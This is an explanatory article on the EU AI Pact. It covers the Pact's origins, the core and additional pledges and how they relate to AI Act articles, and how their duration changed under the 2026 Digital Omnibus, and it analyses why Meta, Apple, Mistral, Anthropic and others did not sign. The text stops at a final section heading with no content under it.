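# The EU AI Pact: what companies pledged, which declined, and what it achieved

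## What the AI Pact is and how it came about

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which the European Commission encourages organisations to prepare for the EU's AI Act before its rules apply to them. It consists of a network that any organisation can join and a set of pledges for companies that develop or use AI. The first 115 or so companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, signed the pledges on 25 September 2024. Meta, Apple, Mistral and Anthropic were not among them. Press reports often confuse the Pact with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a separate voluntary document that was published in July 2025, covers a different part of the Act and has its own signatories.

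### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI according to the risk each use poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels. The Act bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems meet strict requirements, for instance on data quality and human oversight. These systems include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, mainly face transparency requirements, and the Act adds very little for everything else.

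Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and market them or put them into service, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. For example, a firm that develops and sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Many large companies are both. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT.

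The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties did not apply on that day. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), a copy of the clause that fixes the dates, and BIPT's *Application of the AI Act*, a summary by the Belgian telecoms regulator, give the original timetable:

| Date | Time after entry into force | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | 6 months | Bans on unacceptable practices; AI literacy of staff |
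| 2 August 2025 | 12 months | General-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | 24 months | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2027 | 36 months | High-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

The legislators gave their reasons for this order in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They wanted the bans early because of the gravity of the risks, and the rules for general-purpose models within a year because the technology was moving fast. High-risk systems had to wait, since the bodies that would check them against the Act did not yet exist in working form. (The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, later stretched the timetable further, and BIPT now puts full application at August 2028.)

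Under the original dates, a company could keep selling recruitment software until August 2026 without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, and for AI inside a regulated product it had three years. A second recital, which Springlex reproduces beside the dates, encourages providers of high-risk systems to comply voluntarily before then. The AI Pact is the Commission's organised way of encouraging this, and it extends beyond providers, the only group the recital mentions. The idea for the Pact predates the final text of the Act by more than a year.

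### The announcement of May 2023

Thierry Breton, then European Commissioner for the internal market, announced the plan for the AI Pact on 24 May 2023 after meeting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. Breton said they had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable". The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, but Foo reported for Reuters that the European Parliament and the member states had yet to start negotiating over their differences. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, estimated that the law might need up to three years to become fully applicable. Since the proposal, ChatGPT had brought generative AI to a mass public, and Italy had temporarily banned the chatbot over data privacy.

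He was specific about who should take part. In a post that PYMNTS (2023) reproduced, he wrote of working with "all major European and non-European #AI actors", and his official statement referred to "all AI developers". He said much less about what these companies would promise. He told a European Parliament committee about an interim rulebook with the "broad outlines" of the Act, and he mentioned the labelling of AI systems as one possibility. Liboreiro observed at the time that a voluntary pact would inevitably have limited reach.

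It is uncertain how far Google had committed itself, because the reports of a joint plan all rest on what Breton said and posted, and Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment. MLex's *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), a summary of the official statement, reports that Breton asked Pichai to help bring the other companies together, which falls short of a joint plan. OpenAI was less cooperative. On the same Wednesday, its head, Sam Altman, told Reuters that the current draft amounted to over-regulation and that OpenAI might pull out of Europe if it could not comply.

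### From the call for interest to the pledges

The Commission opened a call for interest six months later, at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly in November 2023, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) reported. The text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, contains most of the final scheme's design. Companies would make pledges, or "declarations of engagement", to work towards compliance, and would describe the concrete steps they were taking or planning. They could begin modestly and set a date for doing more. The Commission would publish the pledges. In return, it offered companies help in understanding the Act, public visibility and a chance to gain an advantage over slower competitors by joining early.

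The call was also open to any organisation that wanted to get actively involved, whereas Breton had spoken of AI developers. The Commission asked organisations with internal guidelines on trustworthy AI to share and test them with the others. It planned to gather interested parties in the first half of 2024 and to invite "frontrunner" organisations to publish the first pledges once the Act had passed.

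About 550 organisations responded, but Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* on 8 July that more urgent matters had pushed the Pact aside and that the Commission had postponed the June and July workshops until the autumn, with no set timeline. On 22 July, the Commission promoted a set of draft pledges. Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact Anticipating Compliance* (2024), a post on a law firm's blog, gives the new schedule: comments by 21 August, a workshop on 4 September and the first signatures by October.

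On 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, a Commission spokesperson said some 700 companies were interested in the Pact. Kroet's *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* also includes comments from two of them, Cisco and IBM, which both later signed. Cisco's head of EU AI policy said the company was "looking into signing up" and was waiting for full information in September, while his counterpart at IBM called the Pact's goal a good idea.

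### Joining the network and signing a pledge

The figure of 700 refers to expressions of interest, not commitments. By July 2024 the AI Office, the Commission body that runs the Pact and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, had divided the scheme into two "pillars" with very different expectations of participants.

The European Commission opens Pillar I, the network, to companies, non-profit organisations, academics, civil servants and anyone else with an interest in the Act. Members make no promises about their own AI systems. They can attend webinars in which the AI Office explains the law, and they can share their policies and practices, which the Office may publish if they agree. The Office also learns where organisations are having trouble.

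Pillar II consists of the pledges, which the Commission wrote for providers and deployers. Every signatory makes three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map its high-risk systems and to promote AI literacy among its staff. It may also choose additional ones. The AI Office publishes the signatories' names and asks them to report on their progress after a year. The pledges have no legal force, so a signatory differs from a member that has not signed only in having made a public statement that outsiders can later compare with its conduct.

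In December 2025, the Pact included 3,265 companies and organisations, of which a little over 230 had signed pledges, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). A company that describes itself as "part of the AI Pact" may therefore have only registered for webinars.

The network had some influence on the pledges. The AI Office wrote the first draft, members commented on it during August, and the Commission says the final version reflects their input. Only three weeks passed between the September workshop and the signing.

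### The first signatories

Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, nine days before the companies signed, and accused Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, of having pressed France to replace him. Liboreiro's *Breton quits as EU Commissioner, blames von der Leyen's 'questionable governance'* does not connect the quarrel with the Pact, but his departure left the Pact without its best-known advocate. heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* described the Pact as Breton's flagship project and said it was unclear how much the next Commission would care about it.

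On 25 September the European Commission brought industry representatives to Brussels and announced "over a hundred" signatories in its press release *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). Most reports, including Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, put the number at 115. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gives 116 and adds that the Commission was still updating the list. The full list that the Greek outlet Infocom (2024) printed also has 116 names, but it lists the German model developer Aleph Alpha and "IPAI Aleph Alpha Research" separately, so the discrepancy may come from counting these as one company or two.

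The Commission named IT, telecoms, healthcare, banking, the car industry and aeronautics as the sectors involved. Technology companies dominate the list. Besides the four best-known American names, it includes IBM, SAP, Salesforce, Samsung, Cisco, Qualcomm and Palantir, a data-analysis company long criticised for its work for security agencies. Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, Vodafone, Telenor, KPN and TIM, a large share of Europe's big telecoms operators, also signed. Airbus, Porsche and Scania represent manufacturing. Although the Commission named banking as a sector, no large bank was on the first list, and the most prominent financial companies were Mastercard and the Norwegian insurer Gjensidige.

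Some of the lesser-known companies on the list have more at stake in the Act than the famous ones. Adecco, Beamery and Workday work in recruitment and personnel management, which the Act treats as high-risk, while IDEMIA Public Security and Corsight AI sell biometric identification. Credo AI, which makes AI governance software, and the certification companies DEKRA and DNV get business from other firms preparing for the Act. Dozens of the remaining companies are small and little known outside their trade.

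OpenAI's signature surprised heise online, given Altman's warnings the year before. Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* quotes Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, as saying the company was "proud to support the Pact's core priorities". heise online also remarked that companies often join such schemes to avoid stricter rules and sanctions. They had less reason to sign for that purpose than in May 2023, because the Act was already law and signing exempted nobody from it.

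Breton had wanted all the major developers to join, but Meta, Apple, Anthropic and Mistral were missing from the list of signatories. Capacity's *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact* (2024) names OpenAI, Adobe, Cohere and IBM as developers of AI models. Together with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Aleph Alpha and a few others, they make up perhaps a tenth of the signatories. The rest mostly build products on other companies' models, make more specialised systems, or use AI in their business.

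The Pact's change of purpose explains much of this mix. Breton proposed it in the months after ChatGPT's release, when the worry in Brussels was about the large models themselves. The pledges that companies signed sixteen months later deal mainly with high-risk systems and transparency, and in a footnote the AI Office (2024) left the requirements for general-purpose models to the Codes of Practice. A recruitment firm or an insurer has as much reason to sign these pledges as OpenAI does, and arguably more. The delay had also shortened the period before the Act applied, which the Pact was meant to cover. When the companies signed, the Act had been in force for eight weeks and its first bans were a little over four months away. The Commission left the pledges open for signature until the Act fully applied, and its spokesperson told Kroet that the list of signatories would grow.

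## What a signature committed a company to

The three-page pledge text (EU AI Office, 2024) contains twenty commitments: three core ones for every signatory, ten additional ones for organisations that develop AI systems, and seven additional ones for those that deploy them. A company could sign the core commitments alone or add any others it considered relevant, either at once or later. It could sign without having a high-risk system on the market. According to the European Commission, more than half of the first signatories took on additional commitments, so nearly half may have signed only the core ones.

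### The core commitments

Every signatory agreed to make "best efforts" to:

- adopt an AI governance strategy, with the aims of fostering the uptake of AI in the organisation and working towards compliance with the AI Act;
- map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas the Act would consider high-risk;
- promote awareness and AI literacy among its staff and anyone else who deals with AI systems on its behalf, with regard to their knowledge, experience and training, the context in which they use the systems, and the people whom the systems affect.

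All of this happens inside the company. The text does not prescribe what a governance strategy must contain, and the first aim it lists is greater use of AI, which many companies would have pursued anyway. The mapping is an inventory, and the core commitments do not require a company that finds a high-risk system to change, test or disclose it. The inventory is still a sensible place to start, because a company cannot prepare for the high-risk rules without knowing which of its systems they cover.

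Only the literacy commitment closely follows an article of the Act. Article 4 contains almost the same list of things to consider, but it originally required companies to ensure the AI literacy of their staff, whereas signatories promised only to promote it.

The core commitments seem to have changed little during the consultation of summer 2024. Privacy World's summary of the July draft has the same three themes and division between developers and deployers. It does not mention "to the extent feasible", or compliance with the Act as an aim of the governance strategy, but a short paraphrase could easily have left these out. The additional commitments may have changed more, since Kroet reported on 1 August that the September workshop would discuss a new draft with a "broader scope of commitments".

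### The additional commitments

The additional commitments are much closer to the Act's actual requirements. The pledge text does not cite articles, but the subject matter makes most of the pairings clear:

| Signatory | Additional commitment | Related article |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 9 |
| Developer | Mitigate the risks of using the system | 9 |
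| Developer | Have policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | 10 |
| Developer | Build in logging, so that others can trace what the system did | 12 |
| Developer | Inform deployers about proper use, capabilities, limitations and risks | 13 |
| Developer | Ensure human oversight of high-risk systems | 14 |
| Developer | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | 50(1) |
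| Developer | Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 50(2) |
| Developer | Give deployers the means to label deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 50(4) |
| Developer | Give deployers the means to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 50(4) |
| Deployer | Map risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected | 27 |
| Deployer | Ensure human oversight of high-risk systems | 26 |
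| Deployer | Label deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 50(4) |
| Deployer | Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 50(4) |
| Deployer | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | 50(1) |
| Deployer | Explain decisions that adversely affect people | 86 |
| Deployer | Inform workers and their representatives about AI at the workplace | 26(7) |

In some cases the pledge is broader than the corresponding article of the AI Act. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The pledge covers any decision with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights that a "relevant" AI system prepared, recommended or took, and the company promises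 to inform people without waiting for them to ask. Article 27's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, but any deployer could pledge to map such risks.

The pledge to inform workers is looser than the law because it does not specify when to inform them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

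The pledges leave out large parts of the Act, including its bans on certain practices and its requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also do not cover the technical documentation that authorities use to check a high-risk system, the conformity assessment before sale, registration in the EU database or the reporting of serious incidents. Documentation, assessment and registration would have given outsiders the most to inspect.

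### How firm the promise was

The pledges have no legal force, so a company that breaks them faces no penalty, as TechRadar noted in *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up*. Signatories promised only to make their best efforts to "meet or contribute to" each commitment. The additional commitments apply "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible", and the one on mitigating risks repeats the feasibility condition. If a company's place in the supply chain prevents it from meeting a commitment, it may declare that it will contribute as best it can.

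Some of this caution was arguably reasonable. The technical standards that would spell out the high-risk requirements did not yet exist, so a company could hardly guarantee that it would meet those requirements.

The text is firmer about publicity. Signatories consent to the AI Office publishing the commitments they intend to meet, and to a report on the outcome twelve months later. However, the European Commission later wrote that it had "invited" companies to report, and its website lists the signatories but not the additional commitments each chose. Its page *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* calls the core pledges "mandatory commitments", but they are mandatory only in that no company can sign the Pact without them.

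It is therefore hard to say what would break a pledge. A signatory would clearly fall short if it adopted no governance strategy, made no attempt at an inventory, offered its staff no training or guidance, or refused to report. Outsiders would rarely learn of any of these failures except a missing report, since companies can keep their strategies and inventories private.

Some additional commitments are easier to check. A company that pledged to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, then ran a chatbot under a human name without any notice, would have little excuse, because a notice is easy to add and anyone can see whether it is there. A recruitment system that discriminated would be much weaker evidence of a breach, because the company could have made its best efforts and failed. The text contains no complaints procedure and no provision for removing a signatory, so journalists,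 customers and competitors would be left to judge whether a company had kept its pledges.

The commitments may be of some use as guidance even where they are weak promises. The law firm Burges Salmon considered them relevant to companies that had not signed, because they indicate ways to comply with the Act.

### A company with a recruitment tool and a chatbot

Suppose a retailer signed the Pact in September 2024. It screens job applicants with a supplier's CV-sorting software and runs a customer-service chatbot on its website. The CV software makes the retailer the deployer of a high-risk system. The chatbot is not high-risk, but the retailer may count as its provider. According to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), a company that integrates a model into its own system can become a provider, for example by putting its trademark on it.

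Under the core commitments, the retailer would write a governance strategy, list the CV software in its inventory, and teach its recruiters and customer-service staff what the software and the chatbot can and cannot do. It could keep all these commitments and still reject applicants on the software's score alone, give them no explanation, and let customers believe that the chatbot was a person.

Under the additional commitments, the retailer would examine whether the software put women or older applicants at a disadvantage, for instance, and give a recruiter authority to overrule it. It would explain to rejected applicants what part the software had played. It would inform workers' representatives about the software, as well as any employees it assessed, such as applicants for internal posts. Customers would see a notice that they were talking to an AI system. The retailer could leave out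 the commitments on deepfakes, which would be irrelevant to its business.

### A developer of frontier models

The Pact left out the subject most important to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A footnote in the EU AI Office's text leaves these models to the Codes of Practice and says that signatories "should not" include the requirements on them in their commitments.

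Under the excluded requirements, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, and loss of control over AI as examples. None of the twenty commitments specifically addresses these risks.

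OpenAI announced that it had signed up to "the three core commitments" and mentioned no others. It therefore promised nothing specific about testing its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI was already evaluating models before release under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, but signing the pact added nothing to that policy and did not oblige the company to keep it.

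The developers' commitment to identify risks to health and safety applies only where it is relevant to future obligations under the Act, and the footnote excludes the obligations that deal with such dangers from the Pact. Read alone, the commitment could cover them, because ChatGPT is an AI system as well as the product of a model, and its misuse is foreseeable. A developer that chose this commitment might well have felt bound to look for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI did not announce that it had chosen it.

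The exclusion had a practical justification. When the companies signed, OpenAI expected a code for general-purpose models by May 2025, and a second voluntary text on the subject would have caused confusion. The code and the legal duties followed in the summer of 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. That code and a developer's own policies are the places to check for its promises about catastrophic risks, because a signature on the Pact doesn't show whether it made any.

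### How long the pledges last

Each commitment runs from the day a company submits it until the "relevant provisions" of the Act apply. The pledges therefore have no common expiry date, and a change in the Act's timetable changes their length. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union made such a change in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. By December 2026 the position was as follows:

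| Commitments | Date from which the legal duty applies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Law applies |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 | Law applies |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Law applies |
| Explaining adverse decisions | 2 August 2026 | Uncertain |
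| Governance strategy, high-risk mapping and the other additional commitments | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Pledge still runs |

By this count, the law has superseded eight of the twenty commitments, and eleven are still in effect. The eleven include the two remaining core commitments, the governance strategy and the inventory, if their "relevant provisions" are the high-risk rules they prepare a company for.

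The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. This automatically extended the corresponding pledges by the same amount. But the pledge text provides for only one report, after twelve months. The first signatories' reports therefore fell due in late 2025, about two years before the first of their remaining pledges ends.

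The literacy pledge was voluntary for the shortest time. Any company that joined after Article 4 began to apply promised something the law already required. The Omnibus then softened the article, bringing it closer to the Pact's original promise to "promote" literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

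The Omnibus gave providers four extra months to start marking AI-generated content, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The deferral does not extend to the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. On a strict reading, the marking pledge ended in August, when the article on marking began to apply, so for four months neither the pledge nor the law covered older systems. The practical details are now in the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, a voluntary document separate from both the Pact and the code for general-purpose models. It had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, according to EUbusiness.

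It is less clear when the commitment to explain decisions becomes a legal duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus did not move it. But the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

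Some pledges will end without a legal duty replacing them. The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model by then, it can keep selling unchanged units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If the retailer's supplier launched its CV software before 2 December 2027 and does not change the design, the retailer's pledge of human oversight will lapse on that day, and the Act will not require the retailer to continue that oversight.

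## The companies that did not sign, and the reasons they gave

No company appears to have publicly refused to join the AI Pact. Meta put off the decision and said it might sign later. Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok, X and Nvidia also did not sign, and none of them seems to have explained why, at least in the English-language press.

Several headlines in September 2024, however, presented the companies' absence as a refusal. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* said both companies had "rejected" the Pact, although Meta's statement later in the article leaves the question open. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) made the same claim about X. Politico, on which much of the coverage relied, wrote more carefully that Meta and Apple had "passed up on joining". 9to5Mac quoted that phrase under the headline *Apple rejects new AI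 pact in EU*.

Reporters also differed on which companies to count as missing. The Independent added Anthropic and TikTok to the two main names, while ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* (2024), drawing on TechCrunch, listed Mistral, Anthropic, Nvidia and Spotify. Most companies that develop or use AI in Europe did not sign either. Reporters named these few because they are famous, and some of them may never have seriously considered the Pact.

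None of them was on the European Commission's list of signatories on 29 July 2026, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take a while to appear.

### Meta

On 24 September 2024, the day before the signing, a Meta spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules, was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and could join the pact later, according to Varghese's Reuters report, *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law*. The longer version in The Independent ends by warning that Europe would "miss out on this once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition.

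The stated reason explains little by itself, because a company busy preparing for the Act would already be doing most of what the Pact's core commitments involved. One of the three commitments, AI literacy, was about to become a legal duty.

Meta does not seem to have answered this, though it could have done so in a few ways. Signing involved some extra work and a public report that critics could compare with the company's conduct. It brought publicity and some help from the AI Office, but no legal protection. A company already in several disputes with European regulators might reasonably have thought the benefits too small.

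Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the three weeks between the last workshop and the ceremony. Meta's lawyers may also have wanted longer, but a tight schedule in September 2024 cannot explain why Meta was still absent in July 2026.

Politics may have mattered more than either. Gao and Li reported in *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact* that Meta had recently launched a campaign against what it called fragmented and unpredictable regulation in Europe. Its statement on the Pact ends on the same theme. It would have been awkward for Meta to appear in Brussels that same month to celebrate early compliance with one of the EU's largest new technology laws. This explanation is inferred from the timing, but it fits the statement better than a shortage of staff does.

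### Apple

Apple gave no reason in the coverage of the time, and AppleInsider wrote that it "has yet to say why it hasn't joined the pact". Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, citing Politico, reports that Apple said it was working directly with the EU authorities, which might seem to be a reason for not needing the Pact.

The remark was probably about something else. 9to5Mac, drawing on the same Politico story, connects a very similar comment, that Apple was "engaged" with regulators, to Apple's efforts to bring Apple Intelligence to Europe. Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features the company was about to introduce on its phones and computers. Gao and Li describe continued talks with the EU as Apple's usual answer in its European disputes, including the one over App Store commissions.

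Apple had announced that it would hold Apple Intelligence back from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. AppleInsider reported that the EU side called the decision a "stunning declaration" of anti-competitiveness, and it suggested that the dispute made an early signature unlikely. The dispute may have strained relations, but the Digital Markets Act is a separate law from the AI Act, and no commitment in the Pact concerns it.

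Neowin also suggested that Apple and Meta, by staying out, faced delays to their AI products in Europe or tougher oversight. The claim about delays is mistaken, because the Commission never made signing a condition for launching a product, and signing did not exempt a company from the Digital Markets Act.

### Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok, X and Nvidia

Mistral, the best-known French developer of AI models, was the most awkward absence for a European scheme. ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, noted that the company had been among the Act's fiercest critics. But in the 2023 negotiations Mistral had mainly opposed the rules on general-purpose models, which the Pact does not cover.

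That exclusion could be why Mistral and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, saw little reason to sign. Both companies' main business is general-purpose models, so the Pact had little to do with the parts of the Act that would affect them most. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since it applies almost equally to OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, all of which signed.

There is even less evidence about why Nvidia, TikTok and X did not sign. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train and run their models, while TikTok and X are social networks that use AI heavily. Bustamante wrote that X, like Meta and Apple, was sceptical of the EU's AI laws and had "decided not to sign", but quoted nobody from any of the three. The article also misdescribes the pledge, listing copyright compliance for training data and a ban on certain biometric systems among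 the signatories' duties when the pledge text contains neither.

### Reasons that commentators supplied

Reporters suggested reasons of their own, mostly taken from other disputes. The Independent mentioned that Meta had paused its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator intervened over its use of people's data for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies* listed as "possible reasons" that Apple and Meta might not want to subject their systems to the high-risk rules or disclose their data, and that Meta wanted to keep collecting user data for training. It added that, in the EU, Meta had stopped officially offering its multimodal Llama models, which outside developers can download and run themselves.

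These are real grievances, but they fit the Pact poorly:

- **High-risk rules.** These would bind Meta and Apple on the same date whether they signed or not.
- **Disclosure of training data.** The Act's duty to publish a summary of training content is one of the rules on general-purpose models, which the Pact excludes.
- **Use of personal data.** Meta's dispute with the Irish regulator arose under data protection law, which applied to it regardless of the Pact. The only commitment on training data is optional and concerns its quality.
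- **Open models.** The Pact contains no commitment that specifically restricts the release of models for download.

The grievances could still have made Meta and Apple less willing to do the Commission a favour, but that would be a reason to avoid the ceremony, not an objection to the pledges themselves.

### What OpenAI and the Commission said

Unlike Meta, OpenAI defended the Pact's content. It wrote that the focus on "AI literacy, adoption, and governance" set the right priorities for distributing the gains of AI broadly, and that the commitments matched its mission. Adoption is also plainly in OpenAI's commercial interest. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, told Kroet that its "values and ongoing efforts" were already aligned with the Act's objective.

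Neither company said signing would change what it did. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that it would comply with the Act, and Meta said it was working to comply too. The statements are therefore consistent with all three companies doing much the same work. The companies disagreed about whether a public promise to do it was worth making.

The Commission did not publicly press the companies that had not signed. Its spokesperson, Thomas Régnier, said it urged all companies to sign and expected more to do so, but that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions", Bustamante reported. Morucci (2024) reports in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* that the Commission also pointed out that companies would have to do the work in the future anyway.

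Régnier was right that more companies would sign. The number of signatories roughly doubled, and the European Commission's list now includes Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank.

### Meta's refusal of the Code of Practice

In July 2025, Meta publicly refused to sign a different voluntary EU document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In February, while experts were still drafting the Code, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called it "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, as reported in Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025).

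On 18 July, eight days after the final text came out, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

Some reports of this decision called the Code "the AI Pact". Invezz (2025), for example, wrote on the same day that Meta had "officially declined" to sign the Pact. Such articles are likely to turn up in a search for Meta's position on the Pact, but they are not evidence of that position.

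Kaplan's objections do not apply well to the Pact either, since it excludes general-purpose models and has no legal force. Meta could also have signed only the core commitments, as OpenAI seems to have done, and avoided the few that go further than the Act.

The other absent companies took different positions on the Code. Mistral was among the first 26 or so signatories that Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August. Anthropic also signed, as the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Apple, Nvidia and TikTok were not on the Commission's list in September 2026.

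### The same companies and other voluntary commitments

If these companies had stayed out of the Pact because they disliked voluntary commitments in general, they should also be missing from the lists in five other documents.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Biden White House's voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release. Meta and Anthropic were in the first group and Nvidia in the second. Apple joined in July 2024, two months before the Pact's signing ceremony. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Nvidia joined them later.

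The other three date from 2026. The Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content opened for signature in the summer. In September, six developers signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing and a way to shut models down, but did not agree on shared risk limits.

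| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul 2024 | Code of Practice 2025 | Transparency code 2026 | White House 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Later | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | No | Yes | No |
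| Apple | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| TikTok | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The table lists xAI instead of the social network X. The two were separate companies when the Pact opened, and xAI bought X in March 2025, so xAI's signatures are only a rough guide to X's position in 2024.

Anthropic signed all six of the other agreements, including the Code of Practice, which requires far more of a frontier developer than the Pact does, so general hostility clearly does not explain its absence. Mistral's record is similar except for the two White House agreements, which the American government arranged mostly with American companies. Mistral even signed the Code, which puts into practice the kind of rules it had fought in 2023. Both companies most likely stayed out of the Pact because it was of little use to them, though neither seems to have said so.

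Meta has been more selective, signing the transparency code in July 2026, a year after turning down the Code of Practice. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presented the decision as a continuation of labelling work the company began in February 2024. Meta announced the decision five days before most of the labelling rules began to apply. Breaking those rules can bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. PPC Land (2026) points out that Meta's two decisions are consistent because the codes cover different duties. In its announcement, Meta still complained that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity for providers".

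Companies that sign the transparency code get a recognised way to show that they obey the law, while those that don't must prove that their own methods are adequate. The Pact offered no similar advantage, which may partly explain why Meta signed the transparency code but not the Pact. It cannot be the only reason, because the Code of Practice offers a similar advantage and Meta refused to sign it over its content.

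The White House agreement of September 2026 had no enforcement mechanism either, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". Meta signed it, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". Duball describes the agreement as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The Pact, by contrast, prepared companies for a law that the EU had already passed. A company that wants less regulation has an obvious reason to prefer a voluntary commitment that replaces a law, which would fit Meta's choices fairly well.

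Apple and TikTok are harder to judge. Apple signed only the first White House commitments, and TikTok signed none of the six documents. This might reflect reluctance, or it might be because several of the documents were meant mainly for developers of the most advanced models, which neither company is known for building. Absence from a single list is weak evidence of reluctance, since Google did not sign the Paris Call but signed the Pact, both EU codes and the 2026 White House agreement.

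## Whether the Pact changed anything

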